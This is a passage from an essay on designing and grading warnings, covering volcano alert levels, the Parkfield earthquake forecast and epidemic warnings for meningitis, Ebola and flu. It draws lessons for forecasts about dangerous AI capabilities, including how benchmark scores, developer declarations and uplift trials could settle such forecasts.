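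The team had its biggest problem with lowering the alert level a year later. In July 1992 a new dome began to grow inside the crater, and PHIVOLCS raised the alert to Level 5, as the level's wording required. The alert stayed there for almost five months while residents saw no eruption, and the scientists probably lost some of the trust they had earned in 1991.

In December 1992 PHIVOLCS revised the scheme. It changed "within 2 weeks" to "days to weeks" and "within 24 hours" to "hours to days", and it reserved Level 5 for hazardous explosive eruptions. The new definition of Level 5 was clearly an improvement, but the new windows are harder to defend as forecasts because "days to weeks" sets no deadline. If 24 hours was too short, the team could have written "within 10 days" and given a probability. But an alert level has to serve for months under changing conditions, and the looser wording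 may be the honest choice for describing unrest.

### Two earlier alarms

In July 1976 steam explosions began at La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. Some scientists thought the ash contained fresh magma and feared a violent eruption, while the volcanologist Haroun Tazieff argued in public that only steam was involved. In August the authorities evacuated more than 70,000 people. No magma reached the surface, and the authorities let people return only after an international panel had reviewed the evidence in November. The Pinatubo scheme addressed both problems in advance by requiring positive evidence of magma for Level 2 and including stand-down rules for ending an alert.

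The second alarm concerned Long Valley, a large volcanic basin beside the Californian ski resort of Mammoth Lakes. In May 1982, after two years of strong earthquakes and swelling ground, the USGS issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard, the lowest of its three warning levels. The notice gave no probability and no time window, and without a window it couldn't strictly be a false alarm. But when no eruption followed, the town treated it as one, and local businesses blamed it for their losses.

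Warnings then moved from single notices towards graded levels that scientists and officials agree on before a crisis. *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California* (Roeloffs and Langbein, 1994) reports that the later response plan for Long Valley followed the Parkfield plan, in which each level had its own trigger and message. The Pinatubo team adapted its levels from schemes at Long Valley, Rabaul in Papua New Guinea and Redoubt in Alaska.

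### How often the level rises in time

The Pinatubo warning was unusually successful. Winson and colleagues compared the dates of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes between 1990 and 2013 with the volcanoes' alert levels, starting 30 days before each eruption.

| What the observatory did | Eruptions |
|---|---|
| Did not raise the level | 75 |
| Raised it only after the eruption began | 76 |
| Raised it, then lowered it before the eruption | 5 |
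| Raised it in time, but not to a high level | 28 |
| Raised it in time to a suitably high level | 10 |

Only 38 of the eruptions, about one in five, began with the level appropriately raised, even if a partial rise counts as a success.

False alarms are harder to count, because the count depends on whether an alert level predicts an eruption or describes the volcano's current condition. In about 59 cases, a third of all the alerts, the observatory lowered the level and there was no eruption in the next 30 days. If each alert was a forecast of an eruption, roughly six in ten of those issued before any eruption had begun were false alarms. Winson and colleagues instead call all 59 appropriate, because the volcanoes really were restless at the time, which gives a success rate of 55% across all alerts.

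The study also applied the same 30-day window to every scheme, so it doesn't show whether alerts with windows such as "within 2 weeks" tend to be right. Finding out would require grading each alert against its own wording.

Observatories did better with larger eruptions, raising the alert level appropriately for about 30% of those of at least moderate size. They also did better at volcanoes whose vents are normally closed, where rising magma has to break rock and so causes more earthquakes. The share of appropriate alerts was 14% at volcanoes with one or two nearby seismometers and 43% at those with three or four, which usually also had more equipment for measuring gas and ground movement. This comparison is rough because the researchers knew only what equipment each volcano had recently, which may not have been there when it erupted.

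Winson and colleagues conclude that observatories should raise alert levels more freely, since missed and late alerts far outnumber premature ones. But they count as premature only the five cases in which an observatory lowered the level too early. It is fairer to compare the 151 missed or late alerts with the roughly 59 that no eruption followed. That comparison still supports their advice, but less strongly, because 154 of the 194 eruptions were small and missing a small eruption may harm nobody.

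### Levels or probabilities?

An alert level often combines a judgement about the volcano with one about what people should do. When Sinabung in Indonesia sent ash 7 to 10 kilometres high in 2013, the national observatory did not issue its highest alert because few people were in danger. It waited until the lava dome looked likely to collapse and an evacuation would be worth the disruption.

Some volcanologists think scientists shouldn't make that decision. They would have an observatory publish only a probability for a stated period, such as a 12% chance of an eruption in the next seven days, and update it as new measurements arrive. Elected officials would decide which probability triggers which action, by comparing costs and losses as the laboratory supplier did. Officials could still use alert levels, but they would define the levels themselves. Supporters of this approach also object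 to criteria such as "moderate" or "relatively high" unrest, because scientists can then raise or hold a level without having to say why. In a 2014 exercise, scientists facing a simulated crisis at Campi Flegrei, near Naples, produced daily estimates of the chance of an eruption within a week.

The Pinatubo team had tried something similar on 17 May 1991, when it showed officials a probability tree covering the next year. Each branch gave the chance of one step, such as the magma reaching the surface or hot ash flowing east, and multiplying along the branches gave the chance of each outcome. The officials seemed to understand the tree, but most of the people the team briefed just wanted its best guess. The team never learned whether anyone used the tree to make a decision, and it worried that the numbers, which were subjective estimates, implied more understanding than it had.

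Publishing probabilities also raises practical problems. Few observatories employ statisticians, and a pilot approaching an ash cloud needs a colour code rather than a probability distribution. A single volcano also erupts too rarely to show whether its forecasts are well calibrated, so researchers would have to pool results from many volcanoes. These are good reasons to keep alert levels, but an observatory can publish a level and a probability together.

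### Parkfield's 72-hour alerts

At Parkfield, a hamlet on the San Andreas fault, scientists planned earthquake warnings by setting thresholds for six networks of instruments and defining five alert levels in advance. At the highest, Level A, the USGS would tell California's Office of Emergency Services that there was a 37% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours, and the state would then warn the public. A single earthquake of magnitude 4.5 or more near the expected starting point was enough to trigger Level A. Under the USGS rules, a Level A alert counted as a false alarm if the expected earthquake didn't come within the 72 hours.

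In October 1992 a magnitude 4.7 earthquake set off the first Level A alert, and three days passed without the larger one. The Los Angeles Times' *Swarm of Quakes Triggers Alert in Central State* reported a second alert in November 1993, which was also a false alarm. Two false alarms are weak evidence against the 37% probability, because if it was right each time, the chance of both alerts failing was 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%. That chance would fall below 5% only after seven failures in a row, and at two alerts in about eight years, seven would take roughly three decades.

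Even a modest probability of an earthquake was enough to justify precautions that were easy to take. In March 1991, after a lower-level alert, the San Francisco fire department heard that there was an 11 to 37% chance of the earthquake within 72 hours. It ordered stations to fill fuel tanks, test generators and load spare hose, according to the order published by the Museum of the City of San Francisco.

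### The Parkfield forecast that failed

The short alerts were part of a much bolder forecast. Moderate earthquakes had struck Parkfield in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average about 22 years apart. The 1934 and 1966 earthquakes started at the same place, and each came 17 minutes after a smaller shock. The two smaller shocks were almost identical. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) reasoned that the same stretch of fault was breaking repeatedly in the same way.

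In their model, movement deep in the Earth loads the fault at a steady rate until the stress reaches a fixed limit, when the fault has to slip. A nearby shock might set it off early, as they supposed had happened in 1934, but it could never slip late. They therefore left out 1934 and fitted a straight line to the other five dates:

date = 21.7 × *n* + 1836.2

Here *n* is the earthquake's place in the series. For the seventh earthquake, the line gives early 1988. The 95% confidence interval extended 5.2 years either side of that date, so the forecast put the earthquake before 1993.

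According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993), the Parkfield prediction was the first to be approved by the national council that evaluates earthquake predictions. The USGS announced it in April 1985, giving it a 90% probability, and California later sent a brochure to more than 122,000 households. The official window closed on 31 December 1992 without the predicted earthquake. A magnitude 6 earthquake struck Parkfield on 28 September 2004, 38 years after the previous one.

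In a note at the end of their paper, Bakun and Lindh cautioned that the 95% interval had extremely limited significance with so few earthquakes, and they gave two other probabilities for the same period. The lower one assumes that earthquakes occur at random at the average rate, so the time since the last one doesn't affect the probability.

| Method | Chance of the earthquake by early 1993 | Chance of no earthquake |
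|---|---|---|
| Straight line through five dates | 95% | 5% |
| Separate analysis of long-term probabilities | 67% | 33% |
| Random timing at the average rate | 31% | 69% |

The quiet years were therefore about 14 times as likely under random timing as under the straight-line model (69% against 5%). One miss can't prove that the timing is random, but it is strong evidence against the straight-line model. It would have been much weaker evidence if the forecasters had published only the 67% figure.

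Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, found two faults in the reasoning. The 95% interval allowed for the earthquake coming too early as well as too late, but by 1985 everyone knew that it hadn't come early. An interval that allowed only for lateness would have ended in October 1991, so the forecast had failed more than a year before its official deadline. Savage's more serious criticism was that the forecasters had left out the 1934 earthquake. This removed the 12-year and 32-year gaps on either side of it and made the series look far more regular than it was.

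Estimates still differed when they included the 1934 earthquake. Roeloffs and Langbein describe three estimates, made for October 1993, of the chance of an earthquake before 1995. The chance was 30% based on gaps between similar earthquakes around the world, 15% based on Parkfield's own gaps, and 9% after adding two possible earthquakes from 1877 and 1908. Ground measurements suggested that the fault had stored enough strain for another magnitude 6 earthquake, perhaps by 1986. But stored strain shows only that an earthquake can happen, and this one didn't happen for another 18 years.

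The 2004 earthquake didn't confirm the model. It began near the opposite end of the Parkfield stretch from the 1966 earthquake and ran in the opposite direction. It also had no foreshock to trigger a Level A alert, so the short-term plan had produced two false alarms and a miss. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, add that people could also have expected the earthquake using a simple model without the special theory.

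They also judge the 1985 prediction too vague in several important respects, even though it gave a date and a probability. One was the size of the earthquake. The public announcement gave a magnitude of 5.5 to 6.0, while Bakun and Lindh also allowed for a rupture that kept going and reached magnitude 7. If an earthquake of magnitude 6.8 had struck in 1990, the two sides could have argued over whether it counted.

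In 1988 a working group made another forecast for the same fault, giving a probability of more than 90% for a magnitude 6 earthquake at Parkfield before 2018. The forecast came true in 2004. But if earthquakes there happened at random at their average rate, the chance of one in 30 years would still have been about 75%, so the success is weak evidence of the group's skill. The window was also too long to help anyone decide when to make preparations such as checking generators.

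Forecasters still extrapolate from only a few past events. Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano off Oregon, swells as magma collects beneath it, and it erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015. In 2014 the geophysicists Bill Chadwick and Scott Nooner used the swelling to forecast an eruption in 2015, and the volcano erupted that April. In 2024 they forecast another eruption by the end of 2025, but none had occurred when the year ended. The swelling was a better guide than the time between eruptions alone, but with so few eruptions on record, they couldn't know how far the volcano would swell before the next one.

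### What carries over to AI

The public is as likely to take an AI developer's "we cannot rule out" for a forecast as it was to take "possible within 24 hours" for one. A developer could state the safeguards now in force separately from the probability that a model will cross the threshold by a given date. It could then update the statement about safeguards without anyone grading it as a prediction.

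The problem with the lava dome could easily recur in AI. A model that helps an expert find one software flaw and a model that breaks into well-defended systems on its own could both count as "dangerous in cybersecurity", just as a lava dome and a giant explosion both count as eruptions.

Stand-down rules would also work for extra safeguards that a developer activates as a precaution. The developer could promise to lift them only after two rounds of outside tests, three months apart, both find the model below the threshold. The wait matters because a low score from weak elicitation is misleading, like a lull in earthquakes just before an eruption.

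A change in measurement can easily be mistaken for a real change, as happened at Parkfield. In the late 1980s, two groups of seismologists noticed that small earthquakes there seemed to have become rarer, and one group took this as a sign that the expected larger earthquake would come by March 1992. USGS staff later showed that the apparent change came from how magnitudes were calculated for the earthquake catalogue, which had been revised. An AI forecast that extrapolates test scores has the same problem if the testers change the questions or the tools halfway through, so it should specify the version of the test.

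AI forecasters have even less history than the five gaps between earthquakes at Parkfield, because each AI capability arrives for the first time only once. They can use trends in test scores instead, and pool their results across many capabilities to check calibration. They should also publish a simple comparison figure, like the 31% for random timing, so that readers can see how much the forecast depends on a favoured theory.

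An earthquake or a large eruption is also much easier to recognise than a new AI capability, which may go undetected until someone runs a trial. No trial was needed to see that the predicted Parkfield earthquake did not happen in 1992.

The people of Parkfield could prepare for the forecast earthquake by bolting down their shelves, but they couldn't make it less likely. A developer that takes a warning about an AI capability seriously can delay the model, remove the capability or restrict who gets access, and the forecast may then fail because people acted on it. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they warn of an outbreak that vaccination could stop.

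## How do epidemic warnings handle threats that the warning itself may prevent?

Epidemiologists have two ways of handling a warning that may prevent the epidemic it predicts. They agree in advance on a case count that triggers action, and they attach a condition to their forecasts, such as "if nothing changes". The case counts have worked fairly well, but the conditions have led to long arguments because nobody can observe what would have happened if nothing had changed.

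### Thresholds for meningitis

Every few years, large epidemics of bacterial meningitis strike a belt of African countries from Senegal to Ethiopia, mainly in the hot, dry season. The World Health Organization's *Meningitis outbreak response in sub-Saharan Africa* (2014) gives an alert threshold of 3 suspected cases per 100,000 people in a week and an epidemic threshold of 10 for populations of 30,000 to 100,000. A district of 60,000 people therefore reaches the alert threshold with two cases in a week (3.3 per 100,000) and the epidemic threshold with six.

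At the alert threshold, health workers look harder for cases, test spinal fluid to identify the bacterium and inform the authorities. At the epidemic threshold, they distribute antibiotics, and they begin mass vaccination once a laboratory has confirmed a strain that a vaccine covers. WHO asks them to start vaccinating within four weeks.

A crossed threshold is an observation, but officials use it to forecast a large epidemic in the district. WHO tested that forecast on 136 yearly district records. In one version of the test, a district counted as having an epidemic if its total cases reached 80 per 100,000 people. The table restates the results per 100 such epidemics.

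| Weekly threshold per 100,000 | Hits | Misses | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92 | 8 | about 45 | 33% |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | about 82 | 45% |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 7 would catch the last eight epidemics and add about 37 false alarms. Vaccinating 100,000 people against three strains cost about $360,000, so in districts of that size the extra false alarms would cost about $13 million. After a long debate over whether this was worthwhile, 60% of the expert group voted for a threshold of 10, while a minority preferred 7.

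A lower threshold also brings vaccination forward, but so does a faster response. WHO estimated how many cases a vaccination campaign would prevent in each outbreak:

| Weekly threshold per 100,000 | Vaccination starts after 4 weeks | Vaccination starts after 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 54 |
| 3 | 46 | 71 |

Halving the delay at the higher threshold prevents more cases than lowering the threshold and keeping the old delay (54 against 46), and it adds no false alarms. These rough estimates assume that vaccination protects 75% of people, but they suggest that if a warning system gives too little lead time, its users should first try to prepare better, for example by keeping vaccine in stock.

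The group had much less trouble lowering the alert threshold, previously 5 per 100,000. False alarms at this level lead only to some extra testing, so it made sense to accept more of them.

Both thresholds are still in use. WHO's *Meningitis Bulletin 2026* (2026) lists 103 districts in alert and 13 in epidemic for the season that ended in June, with 13,090 suspected cases and 600 deaths. In one week of June, the health zone of Bili in the Democratic Republic of the Congo reached 9.8 cases per 100,000, and WHO (2026) recorded it as an alert. A case count makes that decision easy even when the rate is close to the epidemic threshold, but the count depends on complete reporting. The country's reports for the season were about 22% complete, so some districts may have crossed a threshold unnoticed.

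A threshold can also become outdated. *High-spatial resolution epidemic surveillance of bacterial meningitis in the African meningitis belt*, a study of Burkina Faso, found that 84% of case clusters were limited to one health centre and one week, so district averages could hide them. It recommends basing thresholds on how common the disease currently is, since that changed after a new vaccine nearly eliminated the main strain.

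### How a good warning can look false

Suppose a district crosses the epidemic threshold, vaccinates within two weeks and ends the year with 40 cases per 100,000. By the definition in WHO's test, the warning was a false alarm. Yet without the vaccine, the district might have reached 150 per 100,000. Forecasters call such a warning self-defeating, because it leads people to prevent the event it predicts.

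In a count of hits and false alarms, a danger that people averted looks the same as a danger that never existed. This is unfair to good forecasters and gives bad ones an excuse, since anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning worked.

A conditional forecast is meant to solve this problem. The forecaster says, "If nobody vaccinates, there is a 67% chance of an epidemic this year." If officials do vaccinate, the forecast lapses and counts as neither a hit nor a false alarm. The forecaster then doesn't need to claim that the warning prevented the epidemic, but the forecast also goes untested. Officials are most likely to act on the most alarming warnings, so the warnings that matter most are the most likely to lapse. The forecasts that can still be tested are a poor sample, because they mostly concern dangers that officials thought were mild or couldn't do anything about.

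### The Ebola projection for January 2015

By the end of August 2014, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,914 cases of Ebola, and their combined total was doubling about every 20 days. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built a spreadsheet model to forecast the epidemic. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) explains that the model divided patients into those in treatment units, those at home with precautions such as safe burial, and those at home without them. Patients in the last group infected the most people.

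The team projected that without further interventions or changes in behaviour, the two countries would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015. It estimated that there were 2.5 actual cases for every reported one, which raised the total to 1.4 million. This multiplier was weakly supported, because the team got it by comparing the model's estimate of hospital beds in use on a single day with experts' opinion of the real number.

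The report also contained much more hopeful scenarios. If about 70% of patients were in treatment units or at home with precautions by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. Another set of scenarios estimated the harm from delay. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of the CDC's role, describes this set as covering Liberia.

| Start of the 90-day expansion of treatment units | Highest number of new cases a day by 20 January |
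|---|---|
| 23 September 2014 | 1,335 |
| 23 October 2014 | 4,178 |
| 22 November 2014 | 10,184 |

In this table, each month of delay roughly tripled the peak. The table was probably more useful than the 1.4 million figure to a government deciding when to send help, because it compared choices the government had.

The WHO's *Ebola Situation Report* (2015) lists 8,622 reported cases in Liberia and 10,518 in Sierra Leone as of 25 January 2015. The total, 19,140, is about 3.5% of the projected 550,000. The Salt Lake Tribune (2015) compared the reported cases with a range of 500,000 to 1.4 million, but that comparison isn't fair because the upper figure includes unreported cases.

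### The argument over whether it failed

Critics questioned the CDC estimate before January. In the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Expert reaction to Centers for Disease Control (CDC) estimate* (2014), Peter Piot, who helped discover the Ebola virus, said that nobody could predict case numbers four months ahead and that it was wrong to assume that the response would have no effect. In November, *Models overestimate Ebola cases* (Butler, 2014) reported that new cases in Liberia seemed to be levelling off and that this raised questions about how useful such models were.

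Rivers (2014), in *Ebola*, replied that critics had misunderstood the purpose of the models. Rivers argued that the models had helped to inspire the international response, and that case counts below the projected baseline were an early sign that the response was working. Meltzer said in Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models*, "Our forecasts are based on the idea that nothing will change."

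Rivers was right that a low count doesn't refute a forecast whose condition wasn't met. But if a low count is taken to mean that the response worked and a high count that the model was right, no count could show that the model was wrong. The baseline then can't be proved wrong, just like a warning that a danger will arrive "soon".

There are, however, several indirect ways to test such a forecast. One is to check its early predictions, before a response has had time to matter. Meltzer and colleagues compared their model with counts from about two weeks after their data ended, and it was 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone. That is a good result, but it says very little about January, because small errors in a growth rate compound. With steady doubling,

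cases = 2,914 × 2^(days since 31 August ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Cases by 30 September | Cases by 20 January |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 8,200 | 400,000 |
| 25 days | 6,700 | 150,000 |
| 30 days | 5,800 | 78,000 |

The CDC's January figure is higher than 400,000 partly because cases in Liberia were doubling faster than the average. In September, a 20-day doubling time would have been hard to distinguish from a 25-day one in patchy data, but by January the projections differed by a quarter of a million cases. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that it might be better to limit projections to about three months, but their headline figure reached almost five months beyond their data.

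Another test is to rerun the model after the event, using what people did. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, did this for Liberia. The original model had projected 23,000 reported cases by 31 October 2014, and the country reported 6,525. They estimated that isolating patients from 23 September onwards had prevented about 9,100 cases, a little over half of the gap. The rest must come from too high a growth rate in the original projection, or from changes that slowed the disease before 23 September. Washington and Meltzer used the same CDC model, so this wasn't an independent check, but it still suggests that the first projection was too high.

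Readers can also grade the scenario closest to what happened. In the most hopeful row of the delay table, Liberia has 1,335 new cases a day at the peak. Liberia actually reported fewer cases in the whole epidemic up to 25 January than one week at that rate would have produced. But this doesn't strictly refute the scenario either, because the response was faster than the scenario assumed. Washington and Meltzer estimated that 55% of Liberia's patients were in treatment units or lower-risk community settings from late September, whereas the scenario began at about 20%.

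Other researchers blamed the methods as well. *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2015) found that some common modelling practices produce large errors and too much confidence. King told Infection Control Today that the predictions were wrong "not only because of the successful intervention". Chowell et al. (2017) point out that most Ebola models overestimated the peak and the final size, partly because they ignored how people change their behaviour during an outbreak.

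That criticism applies to the condition itself, because people who see their neighbours dying of Ebola will become more careful whether or not foreign help arrives. "If nothing changes" therefore described a future that was never likely. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as the promised aid arrived. A hospital planning its beds for January needed a forecast that assumed the expected response and gave a probability. The WHO came nearer to this in September, when it predicted more than 20,000 cases by November. According to The Economist's *Predictions with a purpose*, there were about 13,000, so that forecast was also too high, but by far less.

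The CDC meant the January figure more as a warning than as a forecast. Its *Questions and Answers* (2014) calls the estimates "a warning and a call to action", and *Ebola in West Africa* says the worst-case scenarios helped stimulate the global response. One commentator told the journalist Paula Park that if modellers had stressed their uncertainty, governments might have decided they knew too little to act, though he still thought accurate forecasts with honest uncertainty would be better. It is hard to judge how much the large number helped, because nobody can observe how governments would have reacted to a smaller one.

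The CDC had stated the condition in its summary, but the Columbia Journalism Review found that news coverage still treated the worst case as quite probable. A developer that publishes a conditional AI warning should expect headlines to leave out the condition, and should put its unconditional forecast in the same sentence as the warning.

### Swine flu, 1976

Ebola was spreading rapidly when the CDC gave its warning, unlike the swine flu virus that infected army trainees at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in January 1976. According to Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009), nobody had seen swine flu in humans since the 1920s, and officials feared a repeat of the deadly 1918 pandemic. In March, the CDC's director, David Sencer, asked for a programme to vaccinate the whole country and gave his superiors two weeks to decide. President Ford agreed.

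Vaccination began that autumn and reached about 40 million people. No swine flu epidemic occurred, and the government suspended vaccination in December after the vaccine was linked to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal.

The swine flu warning was not self-defeating, because vaccination can't explain why the epidemic didn't happen. Six months after Ford's announcement, no one had been vaccinated, yet there had been no further sign of the virus. Most people were never vaccinated, and they didn't catch swine flu either. Anyone who claims that a warning prevented a disaster should have to show that the response came early enough and reached enough people.

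The government later commissioned a study, *The Swine Flu Affair*, from the historian Richard Neustadt and the public health specialist Harvey Fineberg. Its chapter *Reflections* traces much of the trouble to a question that nobody answered. At a meeting of advisers in March, Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, had asked what evidence would make the group change its mind about preparing to immunise the nation. Sencer had called a pandemic a strong possibility but refused to put a number on it. When summer came without new cases, a pandemic was still possible and its probability was still unknown, so Ford had no agreed reason to reconsider.

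Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer should have split the decision in two. Manufacturers had to start making the vaccine quickly, but officials didn't have to decide in March to inject it. They could have stored it and named a trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Waiting would have been risky, because influenza can spread quickly. Leading sceptics in the states later said they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a new outbreak, but by then they knew there hadn't been one.

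They also argue for probabilities, even subjective ones. If two experts give different numbers, each has to explain why, and they may discover that one expects a mild pandemic while the other fears a severe but unlikely one. Without numbers, both can vote for vaccination without noticing that they disagree. Some of the scientists did estimate the odds of an epidemic, but only as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper.

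Almost all of Sencer's advisers told him that a pandemic was less likely than not. Even a 10% chance of a pandemic like the one in 1918 could still justify a great deal of spending. The mistake was to commit to the entire programme without setting a point at which a lack of new cases would count against it.

### The pandemic declaration of 2009

In June 2009, the WHO declared that a new H1N1 influenza virus had caused a pandemic. The WHO defined a pandemic by how widely a virus was spreading between people, not by how ill it made them, and most people who caught H1N1 had a mild illness. Bausch and Edmunds (2018), in *Real-Time Modeling Should Be Routinely Integrated into Outbreak Response*, write that the WHO was heavily criticised for overreacting, "whether justified or not", and that critics later accused it of responding too slowly to Ebola.

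The declaration was correct by the WHO's own criteria, since the virus had spread around the world. But much of the public took "pandemic" to mean mass death, and by that standard it was a false alarm. Neustadt and Fineberg had found the same confusion between spread and severity in the warnings of 1976. If the WHO had published separate estimates of how many people would catch the virus and how many would die, its critics could have checked each one.

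### Forecast hubs for influenza and COVID-19

Epidemiologists have since built a system for making forecasts and quickly learning how accurate they were. The CDC has coordinated influenza forecasts in the United States since 2013 through a project called FluSight. Each week, about 30 university and company teams predict the number of hospital admissions with confirmed influenza up to three weeks ahead, and the CDC publishes their forecasts online.

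The organisers choose the event, the dates and the format, so no team can pick an easy question or change it later. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* describes the rules for the 2024–25 season. A full submission gives 23 percentiles for each of three future weeks in 53 regions (the country, the states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico), for a total of 3,657 numbers a week. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* uses a public archive that preserves old forecasts, so anyone can grade them again.

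The CDC combines the submissions into an ensemble by taking their median. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) scored the ensemble over three seasons, using a formula that penalises forecasts for missing the result and for being too vague. They compared the ensemble with a simple baseline forecast that next week will resemble this week. The table gives their national results.

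| Season | Ensemble's error compared with the baseline | Results inside the ensemble's 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 30% lower | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 26% lower | 91% |
| 2024–25 | 44% lower | 92% |

The ensemble clearly beat the baseline every year, but it was overconfident. In 2022–23, its 95% range missed almost one result in five, when it should have missed one in twenty. The organisers had enough results to see this within a season, whereas with one forecast a year they would have needed decades.

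Pooling forecasts has been valuable mainly because it is reliable. The CDC's ensemble was among the top five models in both 2022–23 and 2023–24, according to *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations*. Only two other models ranked that high in both seasons, and one of them was also an ensemble.

Giving more weight to teams that have done well recently has had mixed results. Frutos and colleagues tried six weighting schemes. At least one beat the plain median each season, but not always the same one, and in 2022–23 one scheme had more than three times the median's error nationally. In a similar hub for COVID-19, weighting improved forecasts of deaths, where the same teams kept doing well, but made forecasts of cases less accurate, where the best teams kept changing. If AI developers pool their forecasts, they should probably start with a plain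 median, since nobody yet knows which of them forecasts well.

The hubs' forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they go. In the COVID-19 hub, the error in forecasting deaths 20 weeks ahead was roughly three to five times the error one week ahead. FluSight forecasts at most three weeks ahead, which gives hospitals useful notice for staffing but not enough for new construction. This short range also reduces the problem of self-defeating forecasts, because a new vaccination campaign can do little to change admissions within three weeks.

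### Writing a condition that can be checked

A warning about an AI capability is less likely to prevent what it predicts than a warning about harm. If a company responds to a warning about biological risk by blocking dangerous questions, there may never be an attack, but testers can still remove the block and find out what the model can do. The warner should therefore forecast the capability and let others work on preventing the attack.

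If the developer might instead keep the model from gaining the ability, a conditional warning can allow for this by stating precisely which choice each forecast depends on. To use invented numbers, a developer could give a 60% chance that its next model will cross a threshold by 31 December 2027 if it trains on the planned data, and a 15% chance if it removes the virology papers from that data. Whichever choice the developer makes, one of the two forecasts can be graded. A forecast that applied only "if nothing changes" could never be graded, because something always changes in a year of AI development.

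If neither condition holds, for example because the developer cancels the model, both forecasts lapse. The resolver should decide when this has happened, and the forecaster should publish the number of lapsed forecasts alongside the hits and false alarms. Otherwise a forecaster could use lapses to hide a poor record.

AI developers can train two small models in a secure laboratory, one with the virology papers and one without, and compare them, whereas a health ministry cannot run the same epidemic twice, with and without vaccination. The result may not hold for a much larger model, and training the more dangerous version carries some risk. The comparison would still be better evidence of what happens without intervention than anyone had for Ebola.

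The developer can then answer Alexander's question before it spends much money. It could start building safeguards when a model's score passes a low alert threshold, delay a release only if a full trial confirms the danger, and end the extra work under a stand-down rule. As with meningitis, the developer can accept many false alarms when the response is inexpensive, but needs stronger evidence before taking an expensive step.

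## What observation should settle a capability warning?

Anyone who issues a warning with a deadline has to decide which observation will count as the predicted event. For an AI capability, the main candidates are a model's score on a named test, a declaration by the developer, the result of an uplift trial, and harm in the world. They differ in how soon they are available and who controls them, and the same warning can be right by one and wrong by another.

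The answers can differ widely for a single warning, such as OpenAI's forecast in February 2025 that its models would soon help novices create known biological threats. Suppose OpenAI had given the forecast a one-year window, ending on 28 February 2026.

### A score on a named test

A test score is usually the quickest way to settle a warning. Anyone with access to the model can run the test within days, and a second team can repeat it. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. If OpenAI had defined the event in its forecast as beating most virologists on this test, the forecast would have come true almost at once.

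However, the forecast was about novices making something in a laboratory, and the test involved neither novices nor lab work. Like some of OpenAI's own tests, it could help show that a model was below the threshold but not that it had reached it, because a dangerous project needs several skills at once. If making a pathogen takes both good planning and manual skill, a model that plans badly probably can't help a novice enough to succeed, but a novice helped by a model that plans well may still fail at the lab work.

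A test also becomes less useful once models answer nearly every question correctly, because the score can't show whether the next model is better. Ellison, Lee and colleagues studied this problem in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026) using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. They found that many of the benchmark tasks no longer give useful information about models. A harder group of tasks still does, and recent models have made most of their gains there. Anyone basing a warning on a biology test should set the threshold on those harder tasks.

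A passing score may not settle how high the risk is. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But the results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

A developer can influence the score by training a model on similar questions or choosing which results to publish. An outside team can remove much of that influence by keeping the questions secret and running the test itself.

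Scores are better suited to skills that a model can exercise entirely on a computer. If a model breaks into an exact copy of a well-defended system, it has done nearly everything an attacker would need to do, and testers can check the result in an afternoon. Biology exams test less of what an attack would require.

### A declaration by the developer

When a developer makes a declaration, it settles the warning that day. The developer decides whether to make one, but it also has evidence that outsiders lack, including tests of unreleased models and results too sensitive to publish.

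By this standard, OpenAI's forecast came true in July 2025 if its decision to treat ChatGPT agent as High capability as a precaution counts. If only a finding that the model had reached that level counts, the forecast remained unresolved.

A cautious company may declare too early that a model has crossed a threshold, while a company that would have to delay a profitable launch has a reason to declare it late. If a company says nothing, the model may have fallen short or the assessment may be unfinished. Companies sometimes publish negative findings, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research. A warning that depends on a declaration should require an explicit finding either way and include a rule for resolving it if the developer gives none.

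Outside review can make a declaration more trustworthy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), reviewers who receive one of the company's risk reports say whether they disagree with its key claims, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Someone issuing a warning could count a finding only if no such reviewer disputes it.

A developer's declaration is a suitable way to settle a warning about the developer's own conduct. A research hospital that wants to know when a company will restrict its access to a biology model should forecast the company's declaration, because the declaration triggers the restrictions.

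### An uplift trial in a real laboratory

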